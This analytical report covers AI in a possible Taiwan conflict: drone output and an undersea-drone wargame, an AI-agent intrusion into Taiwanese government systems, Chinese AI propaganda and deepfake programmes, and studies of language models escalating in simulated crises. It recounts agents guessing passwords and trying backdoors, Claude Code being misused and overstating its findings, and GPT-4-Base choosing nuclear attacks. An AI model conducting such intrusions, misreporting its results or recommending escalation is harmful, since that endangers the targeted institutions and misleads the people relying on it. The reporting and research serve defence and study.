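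China leads in drone manufacturing, but some estimates of its capacity are hard to believe. RUSI repeats one that China's civilian factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year, about 250 times what Ukraine built in 2025. More usefully, RUSI reports that China makes 90% to 98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors, so it could slow American and Taiwanese production before a war by cutting off exports.

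### Aquatic Tiger

Undersea drones could avoid some of these problems because they can travel a long way and are hard to detect. In November 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, tested them in a two-day wargame called Aquatic Tiger. A Blue team played the United States, a Red team played China, and a control team judged the results. The players included former military and intelligence officials, scholars and people from industry. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes the drones as uncrewed submarines with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres. AI would control them because they could rarely communicate under water. The drones are still in development, so the organisers had to make assumptions about what they will be able to do in a few years.

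The game began with China ordering all cargo for Taiwan to pass through mainland ports for inspection. The American drones watched Chinese ships without changing Beijing's plans. In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel and then exploded, apparently after a torpedo or an undersea drone hit it. The Red team assumed the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and struck bases in Taiwan.

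By the third turn, China was destroying drones in the Taiwan Strait faster than replacements could arrive. The water there is shallow, and the drones had to enter through narrow passages at either end. They did much better in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where they swarmed and sank Chinese ships. The game ended while the fighting was still escalating. Garlauskas and his colleagues concluded that the drones would be useful in large numbers and alongside other forces, but would not decide the outcome.

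One two-day game cannot show how often that result would occur, and the losses depended on the control team's judgement. The Blue team's leader later argued that the control team may have undervalued the drones, which could act as a mobile minefield on routes an invasion fleet has to use. But the PLA has cheap defences against them, such as nets and modified fishing gear. The drones' batteries also allow only a short sprint, so they may not catch a fast ship. The general conclusion is fairly convincing because it does not depend on an exact loss rate. China could still bombard Taiwan from the mainland with missiles and aircraft that undersea drones cannot reach.

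### Taiwan's orders and the fight over money

Taiwan's armed forces want 200,000 attack drones, just over 1,400 drones to watch the coast, and 1,320 uncrewed boats that explode on reaching a target, according to Eurasia Review's *Taiwan To Acquire, Develop Drones To Strengthen Defense, Boost Exports*. The aim is to hide so many small weapons in so many places that the PLA cannot destroy them all in an opening bombardment.

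Paying for drones has been a long political fight. In May 2026 the opposition-controlled legislature removed the items for domestic industry from a special defence budget, leaving only arms purchases (Liao, 2026, *Taiwan revives NT$210 billion drone procurement plan amid industry hopes and concerns*). The government then proposed a separate special budget of NT$210 billion (about US$6.6 billion) for drones. On 27 August the legislature instead passed its own law, with a higher ceiling of NT$240 billion.

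The larger sum may buy drones more slowly. The law allows at most NT$40 billion a year for six years, and the legislature must approve the money in each annual budget, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Taiwan’s Parliament Finally Passes Drone Bill to Back Hedgehog Strategy* (2026). Spending cannot start until the 2027 budget passes, and the 2026 budget passed only on 14 August. Manufacturers may hesitate to build factories without knowing how much the government will order. Annual votes do let legislators stop paying for drones that don't work. The Kuomintang, the largest opposition party, also agreed to let the defence ministry keep control of military purchases.

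Taiwan already makes many drones. It exported about 210,000 in the first seven months of 2026 for $237.6 million, or about $1,100 each, according to Eurasia Review. The special budget would have bought a similar number of drones and boats by 2031 at an average of more than $31,000 each. Costly boats and surveillance aircraft raise that average, but the gap also suggests that many of the exported drones are simpler than what Taiwan's armed forces need. Officials want future models to use AI to navigate when signals are jammed and to contain no Chinese parts.

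For now, Taiwan is buying some of its more advanced drones from American companies. The navy plans to buy 280 V-BAT reconnaissance drones from Shield AI, mostly for coastal defence and anti-ship missile units, according to UA.News' *Taiwan to buy 292 V-BAT reconnaissance drones from Shield AI*. The drones are meant to keep these units working if Chinese attacks disrupt their command. The navy says V-BATs completed 130 reconnaissance missions in Ukraine despite heavy Russian jamming, so they are better proven than any Chinese swarm. The army is ordering 2,000 Altius-700M anti-tank drones and Altius-600ISR reconnaissance drones, and plans to link drones to its artillery, according to UA.News' *Taiwan launches military reform focused on drones and artillery*.

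### Civilian ships and responsibility

The strait is one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and ships would not all leave it as soon as a war began. In a blockade, merchant ships might sail in convoys escorted by warships. CSIS's *Report Launch*, about a series of blockade wargames, compares the resulting battles to the convoy battles of the Second World War. The PLA's practice of training with civilian ferries makes it harder to tell military ships from civilian ones, because a ferry full of tanks looks much like one full of passengers.

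Even good software would make many mistakes in such traffic. Suppose there are 500 ships in an area, 50 of them warships, and the software labels 95% of each kind correctly. It would label about 70 ships as warships, and about 23 of those, or a third, would be civilian. A small undersea drone would probably do worse. Its mast rises only about a metre above the surface, often lower than the waves around it, and it has trouble identifying a ship more than a few nautical miles away, according to Garlauskas.

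Under the law of naval warfare, a navy may attack a neutral merchant ship that breaks a blockade, but normally only after it has warned the ship and the captain has clearly refused to stop. A drone that keeps radio silence to avoid detection can't give that warning or hear the captain's answer. Garlauskas points out that the Pentagon's restrictions on autonomous attacks may also be hard to meet when nobody can contact the drone. The players in Aquatic Tiger did not work out who would authorise each attack.

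If a drone sank a civilian ship by mistake, the state that launched it would be responsible under international law, whether the fault lay with an officer or the software. Punishing a person would be much harder, because a prosecutor would usually have to prove that someone intended to attack civilians. The officer could say he sent the drone after warships, and the engineers could say he used it in waters too crowded for its software. The case would be stronger against a commander who knew how often the drone made mistakes and launched it anyway, but lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict. The PLA could still claim that a human had made the decision, even if that person made it an hour before the attack and never saw the ship.

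It might not even be clear which state to blame. In Aquatic Tiger, China escalated over the lost frigate because it assumed the United States was involved. A one-way drone destroys its camera and memory when it explodes, so investigators might never learn who launched it or why its software selected the ship it hit.

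## The AI-run intrusion into Taiwanese government systems

Hackers have used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government computers. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser or a command line so it can carry out tasks with many steps. Dream, an Israeli security company, found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation and described the intrusion in a blog post on 12 August 2026. Dream did not name the victim, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan. The next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). The figures for what the hackers took come from Dream.

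### What the agents did

The operation ran from 1 to 4 July. The agents started at one government web portal and used it to identify 21 connected systems and how to log in to them, according to HotNews.ro's *Agenți AI au atacat agenția de siguranță nucleară a Taiwanului*, which relays a report by The Register. One system exposed its entire user database without requiring a password, which gave the agents the names, departments and account IDs of thousands of employees. They got into 85 accounts by trying predictable passwords, and 84 of those accounts gave them access to a department's internal information system. They took more than 2,500 personnel records, which Blanchard and Satter say belonged to the justice ministry.

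The agents worked in 12 waves. When one approach failed, they searched vulnerability databases and published research for another, and ranked the routes by their chance of success. Separate agents rechecked each finding, according to *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026). The rechecking matters because language models sometimes report successes that never happened.

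All the confirmed break-ins used familiar kinds of weakness, such as exposed development pages and a login system with no second check. None needed a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The agents looked for new flaws in two public sample programs, but found nothing that worked on the live systems. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck makes this point in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*.

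Some press accounts exaggerate how far the agents got. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. But Dream, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, describes only scanning them for weaknesses, along with government suppliers and an email system. The nuclear agency is a regulator, so even a successful break-in there would not give anyone control of a reactor.

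It is also unclear whether the hackers could get back in later. Dream says in its summary that the agents installed backdoors, but Hogue-Spears points out that, in Dream's detailed account, a login requirement blocked the one they tried to use. This is a minor setback for someone stealing files, but a saboteur preparing for a war needs lasting access.

### Eight agents, not eight models

The figure of eight refers to subagents, as Hogue-Spears says in a TechRadar article, although the article itself reports that the attackers used "eight open-source AI models". A model is the trained program that generates text, and an agent is one running copy of it with its own task and tools, so one model can power many agents. Dream found subagents labelled A to Q, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, so there may have been 17 in all, with no more than eight running at the same time.

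Dream could not determine which model the attackers used, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. It did identify two open-source components, Hermes and OpenClaw, which connect a model to its tools. Software of this kind can run on a closed American model as well as on an open-weight Chinese one, so the case is poor evidence in the argument over whether companies should release their models' weights.

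### How much the people did

CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that experts believe the intrusion was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. Dream more cautiously called it "near-autonomous". Taiwan's ministry described a mix of manual hacking and help from AI agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable person must have chosen the target and set the objective.

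These descriptions are compatible if a person built the system and directed it at Taiwan, and the agents then carried out most of the steps. Dream acknowledges that such a system needs careful adjustment before it works, so the operation took longer than four days including preparation. The archive may also make the attack look more autonomous than it was, because agents record nearly everything they do, while a hacker typing in another window might leave nothing in the folder Dream found.

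### Who was behind it

There is good evidence that the operator worked in Chinese. The internal notes were in Simplified Chinese, the standard script on the mainland, whereas Taiwan uses Traditional Chinese. Someone could have planted the notes to mislead investigators, or a model could have written them in Chinese by default, but there is no sign of either. The stolen files were in Traditional Chinese, which is evidence only about the victim.

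It is less certain that the operator was in China, because Singaporeans and many Chinese emigrants also write in Simplified characters. Dream saw a "high probability" that the operator was connected to China, according to Tom's Hardware, but someone with that connection could have worked from another country. CPO Magazine went further and inferred from the Chinese text that someone in China had run the agents. Investigators would need evidence such as server records or payments to establish that. Taiwan's ministry says it has determined the source of the attacks, but it has disclosed only that they came from overseas, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

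Dream has published no evidence that the Chinese state directed the attack, and it did not name a group. TechRadar nevertheless says in its summary that China launched it. The choice of target is consistent with state direction, since a Chinese intelligence service could use a list of justice ministry staff to find people to recruit or blackmail, and energy companies would matter in a blockade. But a criminal could sell the staff list. The PLA's request for a DeepSeek cyber range and its cyber unit's visits to Zhipu show an interest in this kind of work, but neither has any known link to the intrusion.

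Dream has a commercial interest in the story because it sells AI and security systems to governments. It says it has raised $412 million. Its strategy chief, Amir Becker, once led cyber operations in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, according to UDN's *金融時報：疑與中國有關駭客利用自主AI工具 入侵台灣政府網站*. He told the Financial Times that every government must now assume it is under constant attack, a claim that also gives governments a reason to buy Dream's products. Hogue-Spears complains that the company published none of the technical traces that would let others search for the same intruders. The ministry's statement is therefore the most important support for Dream's account, because it independently mentions OpenClaw.

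AI agents for hacking have reached the top of the four-grade scale, which is use against a real target. This grade describes the technology and cannot be extended to the PLA without better attribution of the intrusion.

### Anthropic's earlier case

Anthropic had reported a similar campaign nine months earlier. On 13 November 2025 it said that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, a much stronger claim than Dream's. As the supplier, Anthropic could examine the attackers' accounts and everything they typed, but it published little of the evidence.

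Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. Such a percentage is hard to interpret because some steps matter more than others. If agents take 900 of 1,000 steps, the remaining 100 may still include choosing the victim and deciding what to steal. Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. The agents that rechecked findings in the Taiwan operation may have been meant to solve this problem.

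Several outside experts objected that Anthropic had released no technical traces for others to check, and some doubted that hackers could get such reliable work out of Claude when ordinary users could not. According to CyberScoop, researchers thought the campaign still required significant human work. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the agents made thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second, though the training company AI CERTs repeats the original figure.

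Ordinary precautions stopped such an agent in another campaign, studied by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The AI picked its own targets, but according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, both autonomous attempts failed, one because the target had left an automatic login feature switched off and the other because the other target's web forms required a login. Unit 42 said the attempts failed only narrowly, since many organisations are less careful.

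### Volt Typhoon and access before a war

Stealing personnel records is ordinary espionage. Military planners worry more about pre-positioning, in which hackers gain hidden access to power, ports or communications in peacetime so that they can disrupt them once a conflict starts. The best-known case involves a group of Chinese state hackers that the United States calls Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 the United States and several allies said that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems in the United States and its territories, including Guam, and had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

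The American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage, partly because a water company has few secrets worth stealing. The group was hard to detect because it mostly used stolen passwords and the administration tools already on each network, and little malicious software. China denies involvement, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks at a private meeting in Geneva, which the Americans present took as an admission and as a warning over Taiwan. Taiwan's National Security Bureau also names Volt Typhoon among the groups that target the island's critical sectors, according to TechRadar's *Taiwan warns Chinese cyberattacks are intensifying*.

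In a war, China could use such access to delay American ships and aircraft leaving Guam, or to cut power to Taiwan's ports as a blockade began. The effects might not last long. When Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. But a few hours could be very valuable to the PLA if they coincided with the first missile salvo. A routine software update or a changed password can also remove the access the week before an attack.

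The agents in the July intrusion tried many routes quickly over four days and left a detailed archive where strangers could find it, whereas Volt Typhoon did as little as possible for years. For now, agents may be more useful for finding ways into many networks than for staying hidden in one. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, suggests that attackers could adapt the same pattern to industrial controllers, the small computers that operate pumps and switches. They would need detailed knowledge of each plant, and an agent's mistake could reveal the intrusion. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) warns that within years AI could automate campaigns that last months.

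### Taiwan's count of attacks

The National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on Taiwan's key infrastructure in 2025, 6% more than in 2024. It said some coincided with Chinese military exercises. TechRadar described another bureau report that put the number at 2.8 million.

Even the lower figure is about 30 attacks a second, so the great majority must be automated probes that fail. The total is a poor measure of danger, because a program that checks a million addresses for an old flaw would raise it enormously, and a hacker who logs in with a stolen password might not be counted at all. The timing of attacks around military exercises is more informative, since it suggests that someone is practising the two together.

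Taiwan has had more breaches since the summer. In November 2026, after leaks of more than 8 million personal records, a senior official at the Administration for Cyber Security said that hackers' use of AI had become an international trend, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *AI加速網攻 逾800萬筆個資外洩* (2026). The remark does not establish how much AI contributed to the leaks or whether the hackers were Chinese.

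### What AI adds for attackers

Becker argues that the need for people used to limit such operations, which would have taken a sophisticated team months of work. Working around the clock explains only part of the time saved. Eight agents running continuously for four days would work 768 hours, which eight people working eight-hour days could match in 12 days. The agents' actual total was lower, since eight was the peak number running at once. To replace months of work, the agents must also have been faster than people at each step, which is plausible for reading documentation and testing logins.

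Hogue-Spears notes that ordinary scanners have tested thousands of pages at machine speed for twenty years. A scanner lists possible weaknesses, and a person then has to work out how to combine them. In July the agents did much of that combining themselves.

A large state such as China has many skilled hackers, so it gains less from AI agents than a small criminal group does. But it may not have enough hackers for the first days of a war, when it would want to attack hundreds of networks at once. Agents could attack the small suppliers and local utilities that were never worth a human team's time, while its best hackers worked on the power grid. If criminals and spies use the same public tools, investigators will also find it harder to tell them apart.

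Tests suggest that the strongest models can do more than the July agents did. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model completed every step in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result shows what it could do against a weakly defended network. Developers have released stronger models since.

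### What AI adds for defenders

Defenders can run the same kind of agents against their own systems. A competent test would have found the weaknesses that let the hackers in, and Taiwan's agencies could have run one before July. Defenders have an advantage because they can give an agent their source code and network plans, while an intruder has to guess. Agents could be especially helpful in finding neglected backup and testing systems, which the ministry says attackers use to reach other systems.

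Detecting an attack in progress is harder. The July intrusion would have looked like a security scan in ordinary logs, according to Hogue-Spears. The clue was what the same account did next on a different system, and agencies that keep separate logs could easily miss it. AI could compare those logs much faster than people. Michael Coates, in testimony quoted by SANS, a security training organisation, said that defenders now often respond to an attack already under way rather than to its early signs.

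Defenders also have to fix the weaknesses they find. An attacker can use a flaw within minutes, while the owner has to test the repair and perhaps shut down a service people depend on. This is hardest for power companies, whose control equipment may be decades old and can be shut down only during planned maintenance. In the July case, Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing alerts on the 20th, 16 days after the agents had finished.

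## AI in Chinese influence operations against Taiwan

Propagandists, like spies, can use stolen records to decide whom to target. The PLA uses the term "cognitive domain operations" for efforts to change what an opponent's public and leaders perceive, believe and decide. Before a war over Taiwan, China would use such operations to try to weaken trust in the island's government and convince people that resistance is hopeless. During a war, it would try to make soldiers, officials and civilians give up sooner. China also uses military exercises for this purpose, as Probasco and colleagues point out, so a blockade rehearsal is partly propaganda.

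Organisations outside the PLA are also involved. Taiwan's National Security Bureau says the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department and China's Ministry of Public Security direct companies that run fake accounts and news sites, according to Fakti.bg's *Taiwan*.

### How an operation works

Suppose the operators want fewer Taiwanese reservists to report for duty when the army calls them up. They read what reservists and their families write online and find that many doubt their leaders would share the danger. They invent a story that the president plans to flee, and turn it into a news article, a comic video and a worried message from a mother. Accounts that look Taiwanese post all three. A few days later, the operators count the views and replies, drop the article because nobody read it, and make ten more versions of the video.

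| Step | What AI makes cheaper | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Profile the audience | Reading millions of posts and sorting their writers by opinion | Getting private data, such as home addresses |
| Produce the material | Writing articles and making voices, faces and videos | Finding a grievance people really have |
| Spread it | Writing posts and replies for many accounts | Keeping the accounts open and attracting real followers |
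| Measure and adjust | Summarising replies and rewriting what failed | Finding out whether anyone changed their mind |

The savings are largest in production. Researchers led by Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found an AI prompt in a post from a Chinese content farm, a site that publishes cheap articles in bulk. The prompt asked for a version in Traditional Chinese for Taiwanese readers, in no more than 500 words. It also asked for the historical facts to be kept intact; propaganda can consist of true stories. Someone deleted the prompt within two minutes, but it remained in the post's editing history (Jao, 2026, *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*).

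AI helps less with distribution. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, reported removing a network of accounts from China that posed as Taiwanese and criticised Taiwan's ruling party. The operators hid behind internet addresses in Taiwan and spent about $15,000 on advertisements, paying partly in Chinese yuan and Hong Kong dollars. Jao thinks they coordinated the accounts by hand.

### The deepfake library and other PLA requests

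In one of the purchasing notices, the PLA sought an "intelligent deepfake system", software that makes realistic fake video or audio of people. The system would gather public video, sound, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". Users could search the library by keyword or by describing an action, replace a person's face or whole head, and generate new scenes with speech. In a crisis, they would already have footage for imitating a politician. Mandarin alone would reach nearly everyone in Taiwan, so the ten languages suggest the PLA also has other audiences in mind.

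Another notice was for software to detect deepfakes, with four detection models and three sets of test data. The PLA could use the software to protect its officers from deception, or to check whether its own deepfakes would get past a detector.

The PLA wanted a language model to collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and build detailed profiles of its targets. It also wanted to simulate how information spreads through online social networks and how public opinion changes. Such a simulator might compare the effects of releasing a rumour through one celebrity and through fifty small accounts. Developers could check its predictions against ordinary online arguments, but they have no data on how Taiwanese people would react to rumours during a blockade.

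All of these are only requests. Probasco and colleagues also note that some of the deepfake systems were for use inside China, in Tibet.

### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing, give more detail about profiling. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, in April 2025 a colleague sent a link to 399 pages of the documents to Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist now at Vanderbilt University. A disgruntled employee had apparently leaked them. Goldstein and Benson later made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

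GoLaxy, founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, openly sells analysis of public opinion. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that GoLaxy also privately promoted a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that could follow online debates and respond with material tailored to individual users.

Doublethink Lab, a Taipei group that studies Chinese influence operations, examined the GoLaxy papers on Taiwan. GoLaxy had files on 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every resident, according to the Taipei Times (2026). It planned to sort people in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals. In one week before the January 2024 presidential election, it tracked 634,448 posts and replies. The papers also describe at least 100 virtual characters that would talk to target audiences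 in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English.

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any election-related work, and called itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise". If the leaked election report is genuine, the denial about elections is false. After The New York Times contacted GoLaxy, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. Former American officials told the newspaper that US intelligence had confirmed that GoLaxy worked for Chinese spy and security agencies. Defense One (2025) cautioned that there was no public confirmation of direct government control.

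The documents are much better evidence of data collection than of successful propaganda. Reporters could not tell from them whether GoPro had ever generated and spread messages automatically, or whether the campaigns in Taiwan had worked. Most of the documents are undated, and the rest are mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023, when language models were weaker. One campaign they describe used fake Facebook accounts to promote Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policy. It seems to have made little difference, and public opposition eventually forced Beijing to abandon the policy. Goldstein and Benson nevertheless wrote in 2025 that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational" and reshaping opinion on a large scale, a stronger claim than the documents support.

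### What Taiwan and outside investigators have found

The National Security Bureau counted more than 45,000 fake accounts and 2.314 million pieces of disinformation in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it counted more than 2.5 million false or disputed items, about 48% more than in the same months of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). Beijing has previously denied spreading disinformation or interfering in Taiwanese elections.

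The total had reached 860,000 by the end of March, according to IANS's *China set to interfere in November elections* (2026). That leaves an average of roughly 820,000 for each of the next two quarters, so the volume did not rise through September as the November local elections approached. Like the bureau's count of cyberattacks, the total is a poor measure of effect, because it counts an item nobody read the same as one a million people watched. "Disputed" is also a vague category, and the bureau reports to a president whose party is the main target.

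BBC Verify, the British broadcaster's fact-checking team, and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter found more than 500 AI-made videos about politicians from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The videos had received tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the last four months, according to UA.News' *BBC Verify finds more than 500 AI fakes about Taiwanese politicians*. One video claimed that President Lai held an American green card and would leave Taiwan if there were a war. Another put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man apparently taking drugs.

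*九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪聖斐, 2026) reports that supposedly Taiwanese accounts sometimes used Simplified Chinese characters and posted mostly during office hours. BBC Verify also found possible links to Borderless, a Chinese company that Taiwan had already accused of cognitive warfare. Together these clues make a Chinese operation likely, but they do not establish who ordered it.

Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab studied suspicious accounts in October and November 2026. Some had posted for months about food, animals or celebrities before turning to politics. Others combined AI-generated pictures with posts by human operators. Republic World's *China Using AI-Generated Social Media Personas To Influence Taiwan Elections* reports that the researchers did not find the individually targeted messages GoLaxy had explored. On the four-grade scale, AI-made videos and fake personas therefore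 count as used against a real target, while propaganda tailored to each voter is still a company's claim.

### A false surrender in the first hours

In March 2025 *Military Art*, a restricted journal overseen by China's Central Military Commission, published a plan for subduing Taipei quickly. The plan is called "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare" (Small Wars Journal, *China's New Vision for Capturing Taipei*, 2026). The PLA would cut the city off, break the systems that keep it running and cause its "cognitive cohesion" to collapse. A false announcement of surrender would be an obvious way to attempt that collapse. The concept is not yet doctrine, according to *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026).

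In one hypothetical scenario, China declares a blockade at midnight. By 2 a.m., ships are turning back, the internet is slow and Taiwan's government has said little. Then a 40-second video appears in which Lai says he has accepted talks to save lives and ordered the armed forces to hold their fire.

The forgers could copy Lai's face and voice from recordings of his many speeches. A blurred picture would hide mistakes and seem natural in an emergency. Some viewers would remember the green card story, and many would receive the video from a worried relative. The forgers might also break into a broadcaster's website, as hackers did in Ukraine in March 2022 to post a fake video of President Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms.

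That video was crude, and Zelensky quickly answered it with one of his own. A modern fake could look much better, so people would need to check more than the picture. Taiwan's 2025 civil defence handbook tells residents that any claim of surrender during an invasion is false. Military units should wait for orders through their own authenticated channels. To rebut a fake, Lai could appear live beside an opposition leader and mention something that had happened minutes earlier. A Simplified Chinese character in the subtitles would also reveal a forgery.

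If the PLA cut Taiwan's networks, Lai could not reply online, but the video could not spread online either. The PLA might release the video first and cut the connections an hour later. It could also use loudspeakers. One of its notices asked for portable deepfake systems to go with loudspeakers and public-address drones. Taiwan could reply by radio, which people can receive on battery-powered sets.

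Even a fake exposed after three hours could do harm if reservists stayed at home. If Lai later ordered a real ceasefire, some of his forces might also mistake the order for another forgery. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for a related problem, in which people can dismiss genuine evidence because fakes are easy to make.

### Taiwan's countermeasures

In February 2026, the National Security Bureau set up a task force against foreign interference in the local elections, according to *NSB forms task force to prevent foreign election interference* (Chin, 2026). Prosecutors formed another to deal with deepfakes, and the election commission ran an advertisement warning voters about them. The authorities also reported nearly 2,700 accounts to Meta, which said it had removed them.

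Jao's main criticism is that Taiwan concentrates on identifying fake content and pays too little attention to how networks of accounts distribute it. Operators can replace a deleted video in minutes, but replacing an account with real followers takes months. In 2022, the communications regulator drafted a law to regulate platforms, but concerns about free speech kept it from reaching the legislature.

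Those concerns are reasonable, because much of the false material is Taiwanese. The Straits Times' *Tackling doubt and distrust* (2026) reports that police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November and passed on 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation. A senior police official said it was hard to tell whether such material came from China. If the government blamed Beijing for every hostile rumour, it would sometimes be accusing its own critics, and it would lose some of the trust it needs when it denies a false report of surrender.

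### Can AI change minds?

AI can change people's opinions under good conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

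The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Much of its advantage might therefore disappear in a comment thread, where posts are short. But even with those limits it matched world-class debaters, and few troll farms employ people that persuasive.

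Getting people to listen is a bigger obstacle. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the participants had signed up for a study. The videos BBC Verify found are not conversations. Talking to each of 200,000 Taiwanese voters for 14 minutes would take about 47,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 23 people. China could have afforded to hire them long before language models existed. AI could do the work in days, and probably better, but it would still have to find 200,000 voters willing to discuss politics with a stranger.

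No one has shown that Chinese campaigns changed the result of a Taiwanese election. In 2024 they used AI-generated presenters and forged documents against the DPP, which still won the presidency. The impact was probably minimal, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024). Hindustan Times' *Taiwan's ruling party secures decade-best result in local polls, opposition retains Taipei* (2026) reports that the DPP won 10 of 22 cities and counties on 28 November 2026, up from five in 2022 and its best local result in a decade.

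That result is only weak evidence that the fakes failed, because voters cared mostly about local matters such as housing. Shen, one of the main targets, lost in Taipei, trailing by about eight points with nearly 90% of polling stations counted (Wu, 2026, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*). But the DPP has not won the city since 1994, and nobody knows how he would have done without the videos. To find out, researchers would have to compare voters who saw the videos with similar voters who did not.

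Several experts say the real aim of these operations is to make Taiwanese people distrust each other and their democracy. This is plausible, but it makes a failed operation hard to recognise, because almost any political quarrel can look like a Chinese success. Chinese state media also amplify Taiwanese critics of the government, who have their own reasons for distrusting it.

### Persuasion and the will to fight

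Gershaneck (2026), in *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, describes the Communist Party's goal as "mind control". Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, considers that a misunderstanding. He examined 2023 and 2024 essays on military theory in the PLA's newspaper and found that they treated cognitive operations mainly as mass persuasion. In his view, the more extreme ideas, such as directly manipulating an enemy's senior leaders, "remain largely theoretical".

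Takagi has the better account of what China can do now. His newspaper sample may understate what some officers hope to do, since the *Military Art* concept appeared later, in a journal outsiders rarely see. The goal of that concept is psychological collapse. Nobody has tested whether propaganda could cause such a collapse in Taipei, and peacetime elections are a poor guide to how people would behave under bombardment. If food and electricity ran short and American help did not come, Chinese propagandists could do a great deal of damage by spreading true stories.

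## Simulated Taiwan crises and the talks on human control

The gravest decisions in a war over Taiwan would be about how far to take it, such as whether to fire the first shot, bomb the other side's homeland or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Political leaders and senior commanders would make those decisions, and no government has said it would let a language model make them. But American staffs already consult such models and the PLA wants to, so a model's suggestions could reach the people who decide. Since 2024, researchers have tested what the models suggest by putting them in charge of countries in simulated crises. These experiments mostly concern escalation, the choice to make a conflict wider or more violent, whereas BladeAI's software works out how to fight.

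### Eight imaginary nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues invented eight nations, named them after colours and based them loosely on real countries. One model played all eight in each game. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a neutral start, the aftermath of an invasion and the aftermath of a cyberattack. They played each combination ten times, for 150 games in all.

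The researchers scored each action: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. Every model escalated at the start, and no model's score fell significantly over the two weeks. In games with a neutral start, the average daily score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted these jumps.

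These scores depend on the chosen weights, which count one nuclear attack as equal to 15 acts of posturing. In the raw counts, which don't depend on those weights, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action. Only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear after a neutral start, but with eight nations acting every day, that averaged 1.2 per game.

The worst results came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and the reasoning it generated for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it." No sensible army would use that version, but Rivera and colleagues warn that users can remove a model's safety training fairly easily, and the PLA could do so with any open-weight model it downloads.

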